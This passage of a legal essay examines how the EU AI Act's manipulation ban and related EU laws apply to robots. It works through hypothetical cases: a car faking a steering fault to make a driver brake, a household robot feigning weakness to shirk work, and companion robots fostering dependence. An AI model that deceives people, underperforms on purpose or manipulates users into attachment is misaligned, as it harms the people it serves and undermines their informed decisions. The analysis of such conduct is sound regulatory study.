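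According to the European Commission's guidelines, which cite Carroll and colleagues, a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, either from its training data or because those techniques earn it more reward. The ban does not cover a system whose manipulative behaviour is merely incidental, as long as its provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

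The other conditions narrow the ban considerably. The Commission excludes lawful persuasion, which it describes as open about its aims and respectful of people's ability to decide. It also excludes manipulation that isn't likely to do significant harm. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant, though authorities should consider how many people are affected, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. Because the fines are high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, according to *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

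In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, or *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the amended Act also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The amendment keeps the wording on manipulation, but another change may affect which robots that wording covers.

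Section B of Annex I to the Act lists laws for products that the EU prefers to regulate through their own rules. Vehicle-approval law was already on the list, and the Omnibus added the Machinery Regulation, which covers many robots. Under the amended Act, only certain articles apply to high-risk AI systems in these products, and Article 5, which contains the ban on manipulation, isn't one of them. Read literally, this would exempt a self-driving car's driving system from the ban.

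Lawmakers probably did not intend this exemption. The Commission's guidelines, written before the amendment, state that the prohibitions apply to any AI system and that a high-risk system can also be a prohibited one. Article 111, which still applies to these products, refers to Article 5 as remaining in force for older high-risk systems. Under the literal reading, the ban would also, oddly, cover a car's voice assistant but not the software that steers the car. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

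### Would an assertive car break the law?

Leaving that question aside, a car that signals and edges into a lane probably wouldn't meet the conditions. It presents no false information, and the driver who brakes understands her situation well enough to make an informed decision. She loses a second or two. If she crashed, the harm would be significant, but dangerous driving would have caused it, not a manipulative technique.

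The car that fakes a steering fault comes much closer, because it deceives her and she brakes when she otherwise wouldn't have. Serious harm must also be reasonably likely. On an empty road it may not be, but in dense traffic one driver's sudden braking can cause a pile-up, and a company would be running this risk with thousands of cars. The car that blocks a lane until she gives up pressures her, but it is unlikely to reach the threshold if she loses only time.

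Other rules protect the driver more. Traffic law applies to dangerous merging whether or not anyone is deceived, and regulators must approve a vehicle before a company can sell it. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *AI Act and the Auto Sector*, expects many AI systems in cars to count as high-risk because they are safety components, and vehicle regulators will eventually have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. But these rules probably won't help the driver if robots often delay her slightly without putting her in danger. Consumer law doesn't help her either, because it protects people in their dealings with a business and she is not the car company's customer.

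### Would a shirking helper?

A household robot that carries one plate to seem weaker than it is arguably uses a deceptive technique. It gives a false impression without lying, and the person makes a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. The robot still falls outside the ban, because fetching two plates does nobody significant harm.

The answer could change with a heavier load or a frailer person. If the robot's pretence led someone with a bad heart to carry furniture upstairs, serious injury would be foreseeable. A second prohibition, Article 5(1)(b), might then apply. It covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission gives the example of a robot for older people that forces them into activities against their will and seriously damages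 their mental health.

A rehabilitation robot that pretends to be reluctant so that a stroke patient does more is more likely to be legal. The guidelines allow even subliminal techniques in physical rehabilitation if the treatment follows medical law and standards and the patient or their legal representative has explicitly consented. A clinic could therefore ask patients in advance whether they agree to a robot that sometimes holds back.

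For the ordinary shirking helper, the more useful law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits businesses from misleading consumers or using aggressive sales methods. It doesn't require significant harm. A practice only has to be likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. If the robot feigned weakness so that its owner would pay for a stronger model, this law could apply to the manufacturer. If it shirked only because its planner gave too much weight to saving effort, no purchasing decision would be involved, and the owner would mostly have to rely on whatever the seller had promised.

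Product-safety law covers physical danger from the same robot. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a legislative update by the trade association AREA (2026). The Omnibus requires the Commission to add rules for high-risk AI to the regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, the French workplace-safety body EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the regulation's general health and safety requirements apply to machines with AI.

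### Would a companion robot built to keep people engaged?

The closest match to this case is in the Commission's guidelines, which describe two companion systems. The first could fall under the ban because it uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. The second is also human-like and increases engagement, but it remains legal because it isn't likely to cause unhealthy attachment or serious harm. A companion robot designed to increase engagement could fall into either category, and its maker may not know which until people have lived with it for months.

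The guidelines are stricter when children are involved. One example is an AI toy that keeps a child playing by offering praise and digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach when a system might seriously harm children or other vulnerable people. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely. A robot that exploited an adult's loneliness would therefore be prohibited only if it met all the conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

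In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) doubts that the law will work well against gradual harm, such as when a therapeutic chatbot worsens a person's state of mind over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Commission says explicitly that the Act recognises harm that builds up over time. Proof is more likely to be the difficulty, because a regulator would have to show that the robot's techniques, rather than the owner's illness or isolation, plausibly caused the decline. Krook also argues that telling people they are dealing with an AI isn't enough, because they can become attached to it anyway, and some evidence suggests that such labels make them trust it more.

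The Act's focus on behaviour may leave another gap. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) pointed out that a system could change what people want now but affect what they do only much later, and proposed adding preferences to the ban in that year's draft. The final text still refers only to behaviour, although the Commission's guidelines say that impaired decision-making includes the way people form opinions and beliefs. For example, a companion robot might gradually make its owner less interested in seeing friends. When she stops phoning them, she may be doing what she wants, and a regulator would have to look back over months to find the robot's influence.

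Some other rules have lower thresholds. The General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products that have no specific safety rules of their own to be safe in normal use, including for mental health. It can apply to harm that isn't serious enough for the AI Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive could apply if the robot pleaded with its owner whenever she tried to cancel her subscription. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans interface designs that mislead or pressure people, but only on online platforms, so it would cover an app store that sold add-ons for the robot, but not the robot's own sad face.
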